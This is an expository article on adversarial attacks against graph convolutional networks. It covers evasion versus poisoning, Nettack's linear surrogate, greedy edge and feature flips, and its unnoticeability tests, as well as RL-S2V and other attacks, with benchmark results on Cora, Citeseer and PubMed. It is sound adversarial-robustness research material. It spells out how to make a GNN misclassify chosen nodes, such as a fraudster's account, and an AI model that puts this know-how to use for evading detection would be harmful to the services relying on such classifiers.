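# Test-time attacks on graph convolutional networks, and why poisoning their training graph is a different problem

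## Graph convolutional networks and the two moments at which they can be attacked

A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges, and computes an output for each node from its own features and those of the nodes linked to it. Their uses include recommending products and searching for new drugs. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* that adding or removing a few edges, or altering a few features, can make a GNN misclassify a chosen node. A team led by Hanjun Dai independently reached a similar result the same year.

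An attacker can make these changes after training, when the model's weights are fixed and only its input can change. This is called a test-time attack, or evasion. In a poisoning attack, the attacker makes the changes before training, so that the model trained on the changed data makes errors. The two attacks are easy to tell apart with photographs, because a test photograph is normally not in the training set, but graph models often use the same graph for training and prediction, which causes much of the difficulty of the subject.

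### Node classification on a citation network

A collection of scientific papers can be represented as a graph in which each paper is a node and an edge joins two papers if one cites the other. Each paper's features are a row of zeros and ones that record which words from a fixed vocabulary occur in it, and its class is its topic. In the Cora dataset, according to *A Comprehensive Analytical Survey on Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Graph Representation Learning Methods* (2021), the topics are seven branches of machine learning, such as neural networks, genetic algorithms and reinforcement learning. Someone has labelled a few of the papers by hand, and node classification is the task of predicting the topics of the rest.

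A graph convolutional network (GCN) can be trained with very few labels. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016), which introduced the GCN, used 20 labelled papers per class, or 140 of the 2,708 papers in Cora. The citation links make up for the shortage of labels because papers mostly cite others on their own topic, a tendency known as homophily. *Uncertainty for Active Learning on Graphs* (2024) reports homophily of 78% for Cora-ML, a relative of Cora, and 80% for PubMed, a collection of medical papers. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports an accuracy of 56% for a two-layer network that ignores the graph and 80% for a two-layer GCN. Because the GCN relies so heavily on the links, tampering with them can greatly reduce its accuracy.

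### The two-layer GCN

The standard model, and the one that most of the attacks discussed below aim at, has two layers:

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat A\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat A X W_1)\,W_2\big)$$

- $X$ is the feature matrix, with one row for each of the $N$ nodes and one column for each feature.
- $\hat A$ is an $N \times N$ matrix that encodes the edges. It starts from the adjacency matrix $A$, where $A_{uv}=1$ if an edge joins nodes $u$ and $v$, and $0$ otherwise. Adding the identity matrix $I$ gives $\tilde A = A + I$, which links every node to itself so that its own features count too. Then $\hat A = \tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\tilde D^{-1/2}$, where the diagonal matrix $\tilde D$ holds the row sums of $\tilde A$.
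- $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weight matrices, the only quantities that training adjusts. Together they form the parameters $\theta$.
- ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, and softmax turns each row into probabilities that add up to one.
- $Z$ is the output. Its entry $Z_{vc}$ is the probability that node $v$ belongs to class $c$.

For two linked nodes the formula gives $\hat A_{uv} = 1/\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_v}$, where $\tilde d$ is a node's degree (its number of links) plus one. Each layer therefore takes a sum over a node and its neighbours, weighted by their degrees. Suppose a paper has three links, so that $\tilde d = 4$. Its own features enter with weight 1/4. A neighbour with no other links ($\tilde d = 2$) enters with weight $1/\sqrt 8$, about 0.35, and a much-cited neighbour with 15 links ($\tilde d = 16$) with only 1/8. A new edge to a paper with few links can therefore count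 for more than an old edge to a much-cited one. The formula also implies that one extra edge has little effect on a node that already has a hundred, which fits the observation in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) that high-degree nodes are harder to attack.

In a two-layer graph convolutional network, a node's prediction depends only on features up to two edges away. The second layer sums over the hidden rows of the node and its neighbours, and the first layer has already computed each neighbour's row by summing over that neighbour's own neighbours. With $k$ layers, the reach is $k$ edges. Changes to edges can affect the prediction from slightly further away. If a paper two edges away gains a link to a paper outside this range, the new neighbour's features still don't reach the prediction, but the first paper's degree goes up and its weight in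 the sum goes down. An attacker can therefore shift a node's prediction by changing features or edges elsewhere in the graph, without touching the node itself.

Training chooses the weights that minimise the cross-entropy on the set $\mathcal V_L$ of labelled nodes,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{train}} = -\sum_{v \in \mathcal V_L} \ln Z_{v,c_v},$$

where $c_v$ is the known class of node $v$. Only labelled nodes appear in this sum. But each $Z_{v,c_v}$ depends on everything within two steps of $v$, including the words and citations of papers without labels. Those papers take part in training even though nobody has told the model their topics.

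### Transductive and inductive settings

In the transductive setting, the nodes to be predicted are already in the graph during training, and only their labels are missing. In the inductive setting, the nodes to be predicted arrive after training. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (Sun, Dou and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of one party that has a large public social network to learn from and another that wants predictions for its own private graph.

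An experimenter can produce either setting from the same data. *Poisoning × Evasion* (Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann, 2023) leaves the test nodes in the training graph without their labels for transductive runs, and adds them only after training for inductive runs. *AuditVotes* (2025) keeps both the test nodes and the validation nodes, which are used to tune the model, out of the training graph.

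The transductive setting is the older convention in this field, but it fits poorly with test-time attacks. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, point out that a graph altered after training is strictly new data, so the setting has become inductive, although only the attacker's edits are new. They then construct a defence in which the model stores the clean graph during training and uses it for every prediction, ignoring whatever graph it receives. No perturbation can change the model's answers, and it loses no accuracy on the clean graph, but the defence is worthless because it cannot handle a node that really is new. *EvA* (2025), a paper on attacks, likewise warns that transductive tests give a false sense of robustness. The problem mainly affects claims about defences, since an ordinary GCN does not store the clean graph and an attack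 that fools it has really succeeded. How plausible this setting is also depends on the graph. The operator of a social network whose links change every day might well train a model on the graph, freeze it, and run it again on an altered copy, but this is harder to imagine for a closed archive of papers.

### The two attack problems

Write $G$ for the clean graph, $\hat G$ for a changed one, and $\Phi(G)$ for the set of changed graphs that the attacker may produce. Let $f_\theta(G)$ stand for the model's predictions, and let $\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$ be a loss that grows as the predictions get worse. In the form that Erdogan and colleagues use, with the training of the fixed model written out, the test-time attacker solves

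$$\max_{\hat G \in \Phi(G)} \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta_0}(\hat G)\big), \qquad \theta_0 = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(G)\big),$$

and the poisoning attacker solves

$$\max_{\hat G \in \Phi(G)} \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat G)\big), \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(\hat G)\big).$$

What separates them is the graph inside the training loss: $G$ in the first problem, $\hat G$ in the second. In the first, $\theta_0$ is a constant, settled before the attacker begins. In the second, $\theta^*$ moves whenever the attacker moves an edge. This makes poisoning a bilevel problem, an optimisation whose objective depends on the solution of another optimisation, here the training of the model. (Some papers write both problems as minimisations of minus the loss, which comes to the same thing.)

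Poisoning takes considerably more computation than a test-time attack. To score one candidate graph, the test-time attacker runs the fixed network once, while the poisoning attacker has to train a network on it, which in the set-up of Kipf and Welling means up to 200 rounds of gradient descent. A graph of 2,810 nodes, the size of Cora-ML, has about 3.9 million pairs of nodes, any of which the attacker could link or unlink. Just five such changes can produce roughly $8 \times 10^{30}$ different graphs, too many for either attacker to search exhaustively. The attacker also can't follow a gradient in small steps, as one would with the pixels of an image, because an edge is either there or not. Practical attacks are therefore approximations, and poisoning requires more approximation because changing the graph also changes the trained network.

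One way to approximate a poisoning attack with less compute is to solve the evasion problem and hope that the solution also works for poisoning. The attacker computes $\hat G$ against fixed weights, and someone then trains a new model on it. Ngo and colleagues build their benchmark this way. They compute each perturbation once, check whether the model trained on clean data now misclassifies the target, then retrain on the perturbed graph and check again. They report the first score under evasion and the second under poisoning. A training-aware attack instead accounts for how the model will train on the perturbation when computing it. Since "poisoning" can refer to either method, it is worth checking which one a paper used.

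### Who attacks what, and with how much

A targeted attack aims to make the model misclassify one chosen node, such as a fraudster's own account. A natural measure of success is the classification margin, which is the model's score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class. The attack succeeds once the margin drops below zero. A global attack, which many authors call "untargeted", aims to lower accuracy over all test nodes, regardless of which nodes the model gets wrong or which wrong classes it assigns.

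For targeted attacks, Zügner and colleagues also distinguish the target from the attacker nodes, which the attacker controls. Every changed feature must belong to an attacker node, and every changed edge must connect to at least one attacker node. In a direct attack, the target is the only attacker node. In an indirect attack, which they call an influencer attack, the target is not an attacker node. For example, someone who has hijacked a few accounts could use them to change how the GCN classifies an account they don't control. This is possible because the GCN's prediction for a node depends on nodes up to two steps away.

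The budget $\Delta$ is the largest number of changes allowed. Each edge added or removed, and each feature switched on or off, usually counts as one change. For a targeted attack the budget may be a single edge. For a global attack, authors tend to state it as a share of all edges, often 5%. On Cora-ML that is 399 edges, about 70 times as many as an average node has. Gosch and colleagues object that such a limit lets the attacker replace whole neighbourhoods, and they add local budgets that cap the changes around each node. Poisoning can also change labels, and *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets one budget for edges and another for labels. The paper studies certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation within a stated budget can change a prediction.

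*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) classifies attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the trained weights. A grey-box attacker has the graph, the features and the training labels, but not the weights. A black-box attacker has neither the weights nor the training labels, and can only query the model for its outputs. The grey-box case is common in this literature, and in it the attacker trains a simpler surrogate model on the same data, attacks that, and relies on the attack also damaging the real model. Nettack, the algorithm of Zügner and colleagues, works this way, as does the later global attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019). In the global attack, the attacker does not know the target model's architecture either.

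### The test graphs

Four small graphs carry much of the evidence. The sizes below are those that Zügner and Günnemann give.

| Graph | Classes | Features | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 3 | 500 | 19,717 | 44,324 |
| Cora-ML | 7 | 2,879 | 2,810 | 7,981 |
| Citeseer | 6 | 3,703 | 2,110 | 3,757 |
| PolBlogs | 2 | none | 1,222 | 16,714 |

Cora-ML and Citeseer consist of computer-science papers. PubMed consists of papers on diabetes, and its classes are the types of the disease. In PolBlogs, the nodes are political blogs from the time of the 2004 US election, the edges are the links between them, and the two classes are the political camps. PolBlogs has no word features, so a model can use only the links. It is also the densest of the four, with about 27 links per node compared with fewer than four in Citeseer.

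The numbers differ between papers, mostly because of how the graph is selected and how its edges are counted. The table covers only the largest connected component, the biggest piece in which every node can reach every other. Before it was reduced to that component, the version of Cora-ML that Bojchevski and Günnemann (2017) extracted in *Deep Gaussian Embedding of Graphs* had 2,995 nodes and 8,416 edges. Kipf and Welling's Cora, with 2,708 papers and 5,429 edges, is a different selection, so accuracies on the two are not directly comparable. Some papers also count every edge once in each direction, so *Uncertainty for Active Learning on Graphs* reports 15,962 edges for Cora-ML.

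These graphs are tiny compared with a real social network, but Ngo and colleagues still used Cora, Citeseer and PubMed in 2026, along with two graphs whose links tend to join nodes of different classes and one much larger graph. They note that many attacks and defences do not scale well to large graphs.

### The disagreement

In *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2019) classed the early attacks on GCNs as test-time attacks because the attackers computed their changes against a fixed, trained model. They applied this label even when the attackers later retrained a model on the changed graph. Zügner and colleagues had argued that attacks on test nodes in the transductive setting are inherently poisoning attacks, because those nodes take part in training.

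## How Nettack fools a fixed model

Zügner and colleagues began with a poisoning problem. For a chosen target node $t$, they looked for the changed graph on which a newly trained GCN would misclassify $t$ by the widest margin. They judged this bilevel problem, described above, too hard to solve directly because edges are discrete and a GCN has many weights. Their algorithm, Nettack, instead trains a simplified GCN once on the clean graph, freezes the weights, and looks for the changes that do the most damage to this model's prediction for $t$. In their 2019 summary of the work, they state that using weights trained on the original graph makes the problem easier to optimise. They still describe the attack as poisoning because they train a new model on the changed graph before they measure the damage.

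### The surrogate model

The simplified GCN is Nettack's surrogate. It is the two-layer GCN without the ReLU between the layers. With the ReLU gone, nothing separates the two weight matrices, and they multiply into one:

$$Z' = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat A\,\hat A X W_1 W_2\big) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat A^2 X W\big)$$

On a citation network, $W$ has one row for each word and one column for each class, and $W_{ic}$ measures how strongly word $i$ counts towards class $c$. Multiplying $X$ by $W$ adds up the rows for the words that a paper contains, which gives each paper its own score for every class. The matrix $\hat A^2$ then mixes the scores of nearby papers, so the target's total score for class $c$ is

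$$s_c = \sum_v [\hat A^2]_{tv}\,[XW]_{vc}.$$

The weight $[\hat A^2]_{tv}$ is zero for any node $v$ more than two steps away from $t$.

In the real GCN, the ReLU lets the effect of one word depend on which other words occur in the same neighbourhood. The surrogate loses this dependence, so a word in a given paper always adds the same amount to the target's score. This simplification lets Nettack calculate exactly how any single change to the graph affects the surrogate.

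Nettack tries to maximise the surrogate loss

$$\mathcal L_s = \max_{c \neq c_{\text{old}}} s_c - s_{c_{\text{old}}},$$

which is the score of the best wrong class minus the score of the old class. The old class $c_{\text{old}}$ is the target's class in the clean graph, either the true one or the one that the model predicted. The softmax doesn't appear in the loss because it divides every class's value by the same total, which cancels in the difference between two log-probabilities. The loss is negative as long as the surrogate assigns $t$ to its old class, and it becomes positive when the prediction flips.

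### The algorithm

Nettack builds its perturbation one change at a time:

1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph and freeze $W$.
2. List the allowed changes. These are the edges that touch an attacker node and the features that belong to one, except for any change that fails one of the two tests for unnoticeability described below.
3. For each allowed edge, compute what the surrogate loss would be if that edge were flipped, which means adding it if it is absent and removing it if it is present. Do the same for each allowed feature.
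4. Apply the one change that gives the highest loss.
5. Go back to step 2 with the changed graph, and stop when the budget $\Delta$ runs out.

Nettack keeps making changes after the surrogate's prediction has flipped. This helps because the real model differs from the surrogate, and a wrong prediction is more likely to carry over to the real model if the surrogate makes it by a wide margin. The search is greedy, so it can miss a pair of changes that only work well together.

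### An example with four nodes

Suppose a graph has four nodes, $t$, $a$, $b$ and $d$, and two edges, $t$–$a$ and $b$–$d$. There are two classes. Each node's own score for the target's old class, minus its own score for the other class, is $+1$ for $t$ and $a$ and $-3$ for $b$ and $d$. So $t$ and $a$ look like members of the old class, and $b$ and $d$ look like members of the other.

Every node has one link, so $\tilde d = 2$ throughout. The target's row of $\hat A^2$ has weight 0.5 for $t$ and $a$, and zero for $b$ and $d$. The target's total is therefore $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1.00$. This total is the negative of the surrogate loss, so the attacker has to bring it below zero.

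Now add the edge $t$–$b$. The value of $\tilde d$ rises to 3 for both $t$ and $b$, and the target's new weights are 0.389 for $t$, 0.340 for $a$, 0.222 for $b$ and 0.136 for $d$. The total becomes

$$0.389 + 0.340 - 3 \times (0.222 + 0.136) \approx -0.35,$$

and the target's class flips. The new edge lowers the total in two ways. It brings in the strongly negative scores of $b$ and, through $b$, of $d$, and it also reduces the weight of the two nodes that supported the old class.

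A feature change lowers the total less here. Suppose the attacker adds a word to $t$ that lowers $t$'s own difference from $+1$ to $0$. The weights don't change, so the total falls only to $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.50$. The table compares these changes with two others.

| Single change | Target's total |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Remove edge $t$–$a$ | 1.00 |
| Lower $t$'s own difference by 1 | 0.50 |
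| Add edge $a$–$b$ | 0.35 |
| Add edge $t$–$b$ | −0.35 |

Nettack would add $t$–$b$, or $t$–$d$, which has the same effect by symmetry. Adding $a$–$b$ is an indirect attack, since it doesn't change the target's own links. It fails because the scores of $b$ reach $t$ only through $a$, and those of $d$ don't reach $t$. Even if the attacker also adds $a$–$d$, the total is still slightly positive, at 0.03.

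The example also shows why Nettack must rescore the candidates after every change. On the clean graph, adding $t$–$d$ would lower the total by 1.35. After $t$–$b$ is added, adding $t$–$d$ lowers it by only 0.62, to −0.97, because $d$ already contributed through $b$ and the target's weights were spread over more nodes.

### Scoring thousands of changes quickly

Multiplying out $\hat A^2$ for every candidate edge would be slow. Zügner and colleagues avoid this by updating only the parts that change. Written out, the weight of node $v$ in the target's score is

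$$[\hat A^2]_{tv} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_t\,\tilde d_v}} \sum_k \frac{\tilde A_{tk}\,\tilde A_{kv}}{\tilde d_k}.$$

The sum covers every two-step walk from $t$ to $v$ through a middle node $k$, including walks that use a node's link to itself. A walk counts for less if its middle node has many links.

Flipping an edge between nodes $m$ and $n$ can change only a few of these terms. It changes the degrees of $m$ and $n$ and creates or destroys walks that use the edge, but the terms for walks through other middle nodes stay the same. Nettack takes the old value, subtracts the terms that changed, and adds their new values. Updating one weight this way takes constant time, regardless of the graph's size. In the four-node example, the weight of $d$ was zero before the attacker added $t$–$b$. The new edge creates exactly one walk from $t$ to $d$, through $b$, whose $\tilde d$ is now 3. The new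 weight is $\frac{1}{\sqrt{3 \times 2}} \times \frac13 \approx 0.136$, which agrees with the value above.

Features are simpler still. A change to a word leaves the edges alone, so $\hat A^2$ is a constant. Nettack also fixes the competing class $c$ as the wrong class that currently has the highest score. The loss is then linear in $X$, and flipping the entry for word $i$ in paper $u$ changes it by

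$$\pm\,[\hat A^2]_{tu}\,\big(W_{ic} - W_{i c_{\text{old}}}\big),$$

with a plus sign if the attacker adds the word and a minus sign if the attacker removes it. The effect of one word doesn't depend on the attacker's other word changes as long as the competing class stays the same. Nettack can therefore read the best feature change directly from these values. If some third class overtakes $c$ because of the change, the true loss is even higher than the formula predicts, so the error is in the attacker's favour.

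The running time of the whole algorithm is

$$O\big(\Delta \cdot |\mathcal A| \cdot (N \cdot h_t + D)\big),$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of attacker nodes, $N$ the number of nodes, $D$ the number of features, and $h_t$ the number of nodes within two steps of the target. In each of the $\Delta$ rounds, every attacker node has up to $N$ possible edges and $D$ possible features to score. Scoring an edge means updating the weights of the $h_t$ nodes near the target, while a feature takes constant time.

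In a direct attack on Cora-ML, Nettack scores at most 2,809 edges and 2,879 features per round, or about 28,000 candidates for a budget of five changes. Ngo and colleagues timed Nettack on Cora at about 20 seconds for 50 targets with one change each, and 63 seconds with five changes each. The factor $N$ slows the attack on larger graphs. On OGB-arXiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers, Ngo and colleagues could fully evaluate only three attacks within their 120-hour limit, and Nettack was not one of them.

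### Why Nettack does not rely on gradients for edges

Each entry of $A$ can only be 0 or 1, so flipping an edge changes its entry by a full unit. An attacker could treat the entries as continuous and flip the edge with the most promising gradient, but the gradient measures how the loss responds to a very small change in an entry, and it may poorly predict the effect of a flip.

In the four-node example, as the weight of the edge $t$–$b$ grows continuously from 0 to 1, the target's total initially falls at a rate of 2.875 per unit of weight. At that constant rate, the total would end at $1 - 2.875 \approx -1.88$, but the true value is −0.35. The initial gradient overstates the drop by a factor of more than two because increasing the edge's weight also raises the degrees of $t$ and $b$, which weakens the edge's effect.

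Zügner and colleagues plotted the gradient against the actual loss for several edges and found that the two often disagreed. In two of the cases they point out, the gradient had the wrong sign, so an attacker who followed it would have helped the target. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022) plots how the gradient varies as an edge goes from 0 to 1, and finds that its value at a single point can overestimate or underestimate the effect of flipping the edge. It proposes using the gradient over the whole interval instead. In the four-node example, averaging the gradient from 0 to 1 gives exactly the true drop of 1.35.

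*EvA* raises a second objection to gradients. Even an accurate gradient describes each edge separately, but two flips that would each raise the loss on their own can lower it together. Nettack only partly avoids this problem. It computes the exact effect of each flip given the changes already made, but it still scores and chooses flips one at a time.

### Two tests for unnoticeable changes

Nobody can judge by eye whether an altered graph of thousands of nodes still seems normal, as a person can with a photograph. Zügner and colleagues argue that a budget alone may not keep a changed graph realistic, especially if the budget is large, so they allow only changes that preserve two statistical properties of the clean graph.

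The first property is the distribution of degrees. In many real networks, the share of nodes with degree $x$ falls roughly in proportion to $x^{-\alpha}$, a pattern known as a power law, so that most nodes have few links and a few nodes have very many. Nettack estimates $\alpha$ three times: for the clean graph, for the changed graph, and for the degrees of both graphs pooled together. It then compares how well a single power law fits all the degrees with how well two separate power laws fit them. The test statistic $\Lambda$ is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods, and it is close to zero when a single law fits almost as well as two. Nettack accepts an edge change only if $\Lambda$ stays below about 0.004. (The likelihood formula in the original 2018 conference paper has a plus sign where a minus sign should be. Zügner and colleagues note the error on their project page and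 have corrected the later version of the paper and the code.)

The cutoff of 0.004 is deliberately strict. Zügner and colleagues set it using a p-value of 0.95, whereas a test for whether two samples came from different distributions would normally use 0.05, which corresponds to a $\Lambda$ of about 3.84. Two sets of degrees drawn at random from the same power law would fail Nettack's test 95% of the time, so a changed graph that passes is closer to the original than most such pairs are to each other. Nettack always compares the changed graph with the original one, so small shifts can't accumulate unnoticed from round to round. The test takes constant time per edge because a flip changes only two degrees, each by one.

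The second property is which features occur together. Counting how often each word occurs in the whole collection would not reveal much, since one extra occurrence hardly changes the count. A reader might still notice two words in the same abstract that have never appeared together before. Nettack therefore links any two words that occur together in at least one paper of the clean graph. It may add word $i$ to paper $u$ only if

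$$\sum_{\substack{j \in S_u \\ j \sim i}} \frac{1}{d_j} \;>\; \frac12 \sum_{j \in S_u} \frac{1}{d_j}.$$

Here $S_u$ is the set of words originally in the paper, $j \sim i$ means that words $i$ and $j$ have occurred together, and $d_j$ is the number of other words that have occurred with $j$. Zügner and colleagues describe this as a random walk that starts at a random word of the paper and moves to a random word linked to it. The walk must reach the new word with at least half the highest possible probability.

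Suppose a paper contains "bayesian", which has occurred with 100 other words, "sampling", which has occurred with 200, and "method", which has occurred with 1,000. Their values of $1/d_j$ are 0.010, 0.005 and 0.001, so the threshold, half their sum, is 0.008. A new word that has occurred only with "bayesian" scores 0.010 and passes. A new word that has occurred with both "sampling" and "method" scores 0.006 and fails. Common words such as "method" carry little weight because they have occurred with almost every other word. The attacker can always remove a word, since this creates no new combination.

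The words that Nettack inserted most often show the effect of the second test. The table lists the top seven for three classes of papers. The number after each word is how often it occurs in papers of that class in the clean data.

| Class of paper | Words inserted with the test | Words inserted without the test |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | probabilistic (25), probability (38), bayesian (28), inference (27), probabilities (20), observations (9), estimation (35) | efforts (2), david (0), averages (2), accomplished (3), generality (1), expectation (10), specifications (0) |
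| Theory | driven (3), increase (8), heuristic (4), approach (56), describes (20), performing (7), allow (11) | designer (0), assist (0), disjunctive (7), interface (1), driven (3), refinement (0), refines (0) |
| Probabilistic models | difference (2), solve (3), previously (12), control (16), reported (1), represents (8), steps (5) | calls (1), chemical (0), unseen (1), corporation (3), fourier (1), expressed (2), robots (0) |

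Without the test, Nettack mostly inserted words that are rare or absent in the class, such as "david" in papers on neural networks. These words probably have large weights in $W$ because they happened to occur in a few training papers of another class. With the test, the words inserted into papers on neural networks came from the vocabulary of probabilistic models, a neighbouring topic, and a word like "bayesian" would be unsurprising in such a paper. The effect was less striking for the other two classes, where Nettack mostly inserted ordinary words such as "approach" and "previously".

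Both tests take little computation, but later work casts doubt on how much protection the degree test offers, because an attacker who knows about it can evade it with almost no loss of effect. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, studied the degree test along with three similar tests. They let PGD, an attack that chooses edges by gradient, propose four times as many changes to the Cora graph as it needed, then kept the changes that disturbed a given test least. The scores that should have revealed the attack fell by between 64% and 100%, while the attack lost at most two percentage points of its effect. When they used the degree test to choose the changes, the attack became more effective.

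Jo and colleagues also found that such an attacker could change more than 10% of the edges before any of the four tests detected a difference at the usual p-value of 0.05. This result is less relevant to Nettack, whose cutoff is far stricter. But the attacker adopts that cutoff voluntarily, and a defender who raised an alarm whenever $\Lambda$ exceeded 0.004 would also flag a great many innocent changes.

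*Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021) raises a more basic objection. Comparing two degree distributions requires the original graph, and a defender who has that graph can simply train on it. Even a clear change in the distribution doesn't show which edges are malicious. The point about training on the original graph applies to poisoning but is weaker for a test-time attack, where the defender did train on the clean graph and the model fails anyway. The operator of a social network could keep an old copy of the graph for comparison, but would then have to separate the attacker's few edges from all the genuine links added since.

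A defender may do better to look at individual changes. The extended journal version of the Nettack work, *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020), identifies patterns in the perturbations and presents them as a first step towards detecting attacks. In the four-node example, the pattern would be easy to see because the attacker's best edge joins the target to a node that strongly resembles another class.

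Software versions of Nettack differ in which changes they allow. greatx, a later library of attacks on graphs, uses the same cutoff of 0.004 but also excludes any edge removal that would leave a node with no links, such as removing $t$–$a$ in the four-node example. By default it changes only edges, and the user has to switch on feature changes. Results that a later paper reports for "Nettack" may therefore come from a narrower attack than the original.

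### Results on the frozen surrogate and on a frozen GCN

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on Cora-ML, Citeseer and PolBlogs. They labelled 20% of the nodes, using half of these to train the surrogate and the other half to decide when to stop training. Among the test nodes that the surrogate classified correctly, they chose 40 targets: the 10 with the widest margins, the 10 with the narrowest, and 20 at random. For indirect attacks, they picked five random neighbours of the target as attacker nodes. They repeated the experiment for five random splits of the data.

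When Nettack could alter both edges and features, about three changes pushed the average loss above zero on the frozen surrogate for Cora-ML. That average covers easy and hard targets, so three changes may not have fooled the surrogate on every one. Changing only edges raised the loss much further than changing only features, as one would expect if a new edge brings in the scores of a whole neighbourhood while a new word adds a single row of $W$. Direct attacks also needed fewer changes than indirect ones, whose influence has to reach the target through a neighbour.

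The attack also has to work on a real GCN, with its ReLU in place. Zügner and colleagues set the budget to the target's degree plus two, since nodes with more links are harder to attack. They first tested a GCN trained on the clean graph, keeping its weights fixed. Direct attacks were extremely successful, and indirect attacks were weaker but still worked on some targets. Direct attacks also remained effective after retraining. The surrogate is therefore close enough to a GCN for the attack to carry over, at least on these graphs. However, the budget is generous: a paper with three links can receive five changes, enough to cut all three and add two new ones. A model that misclassifies the paper after these changes is still wrong, but its input no longer contains any of the paper's original links.

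Ngo and colleagues used a much smaller budget of one edge flip. They tuned the GCN before attacking it and included the 10 correctly classified nodes with the most links among their 50 targets. With the GCN's weights fixed, Nettack fooled it on 29.6% of the targets in Cora, 28.1% in Citeseer and 33.7% in PubMed. Eight years after its publication, Nettack had the best average rank of the seven attacks on these three graphs, across all budgets and several types of GNN.

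In the same benchmark, PR-BCD, a newer attack that uses a GCN as its surrogate, did better than Nettack at every budget on Cora and Citeseer when the victim was also a GCN. It lost this advantage on other types of GNN, where its surrogate no longer matched the victim. A surrogate that keeps the ReLU can therefore produce a stronger attack on a GCN, but Nettack's linear surrogate transfers better to models the attacker doesn't know.

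Nettack did very badly on two graphs of Wikipedia pages, Squirrel and Chameleon, whose links tend to join pages of different classes. With one edge, it fooled the fixed GCN on only 1.9% of the targets in Squirrel and 3.1% in Chameleon. FGA, an attack that chooses edges by gradient, fooled it on 62.4% in both graphs. The GCN was easy to fool there, so the weakness lies in how Nettack chooses its edge. This may be because the surrogate, which only takes weighted sums over neighbours, poorly approximates a GCN that has learned to classify nodes whose neighbours mostly belong to other classes.

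## Other attacks on fixed models, and what they established together

Liu and colleagues classed two other works as test-time attacks alongside Nettack. Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, trained an attacker to choose edges by trial and error. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks*, added new nodes to the graph without changing the existing ones. Later researchers found faster ways to search for edges and applied the attacks to much larger graphs and newer models.

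### RL-S2V, an attacker that learns by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries out sequences of actions and adjusts its choices according to the rewards they bring. RL-S2V, the main algorithm of Dai and colleagues, treats an attack as a sequence of this kind:

- The state is the graph as changed so far, together with the target node.
- An action flips one edge.
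- The sequence ends when the agent has used up its budget of $\Delta$ flips.
- The reward comes only at the end. It is $+1$ if the fixed model now misclassifies the target and $-1$ if the model is still right. Every earlier step earns zero.

The agent therefore needs nothing from the model except its predicted label. The difficulty is to work out how much an early flip contributed to a success several flips later. RL-S2V uses Q-learning for this, which estimates the final reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and then choosing as well as possible:

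$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \max_{a'} Q^*(s_{t+1},a').$$

Since $r$ is zero until the last step, an early flip is worth exactly as much as the best continuation it leaves open.

Scoring every pair of nodes would take a lot of computation, so the agent picks one end of the edge and then the other. On Cora, with 2,708 nodes, this replaces about 3.7 million scores per flip with about 5,400. The function $Q^*$ is a GNN, and the agent uses the same one for every target. Once trained, the agent can attack nodes or graphs it has never seen without querying the model about them.

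### Gradient and genetic variants

Dai and colleagues also designed attacks for attackers who know more about the model. GradArgmax gives every pair of nodes a coefficient, 1 if an edge joins them and 0 if not, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each coefficient. It then greedily picks the pairs whose gradients are largest in magnitude, adding an edge where the gradient is positive and removing one where it is negative. This takes at least $N^2$ operations for $N$ nodes, and it relies on the same gradients that can be a poor guide to the effect of adding or removing a whole edge.

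GeneticAlg needs no gradients. It keeps a population of 100 changed graphs and scores each by the model's loss. Over ten rounds, it selects the most damaging graphs, combines edges from pairs of them, and randomly moves one end of some of the changed edges.

| Attack | What the attacker needs from the model |
|---|---|
| GradArgmax | Full access, including gradients |
| GeneticAlg | Predicted probabilities |
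| RL-S2V | Predicted labels while the agent trains, nothing for new targets |
| Random flips | Nothing |

### Results on whole graphs and on single nodes

In their first experiment, on classifying whole graphs, Dai and colleagues generated 15,000 random graphs with one, two or three connected components and trained a GNN to count the components. The attacker could add or delete edges as long as the true count stayed the same. A program can check this exactly, so any wrong answer is the model's mistake.

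On graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, the model was right 93% to 98% of the time, depending on its number of layers. RL-S2V reduced this to between 49% and 61%, and GeneticAlg to between 42% and 60%. Random guessing would score 33%. RL-S2V reduced accuracy about as much on 150 new graphs that it could not query. GradArgmax was less effective, leaving accuracy at 65% to 75%, probably because the model pools all the nodes before making a prediction, which makes the gradients of most edges similar. Some models remained accurate under attack. For example, on graphs of 15 to 20 nodes, a five-layer model still scored 91% under RL-S2V.

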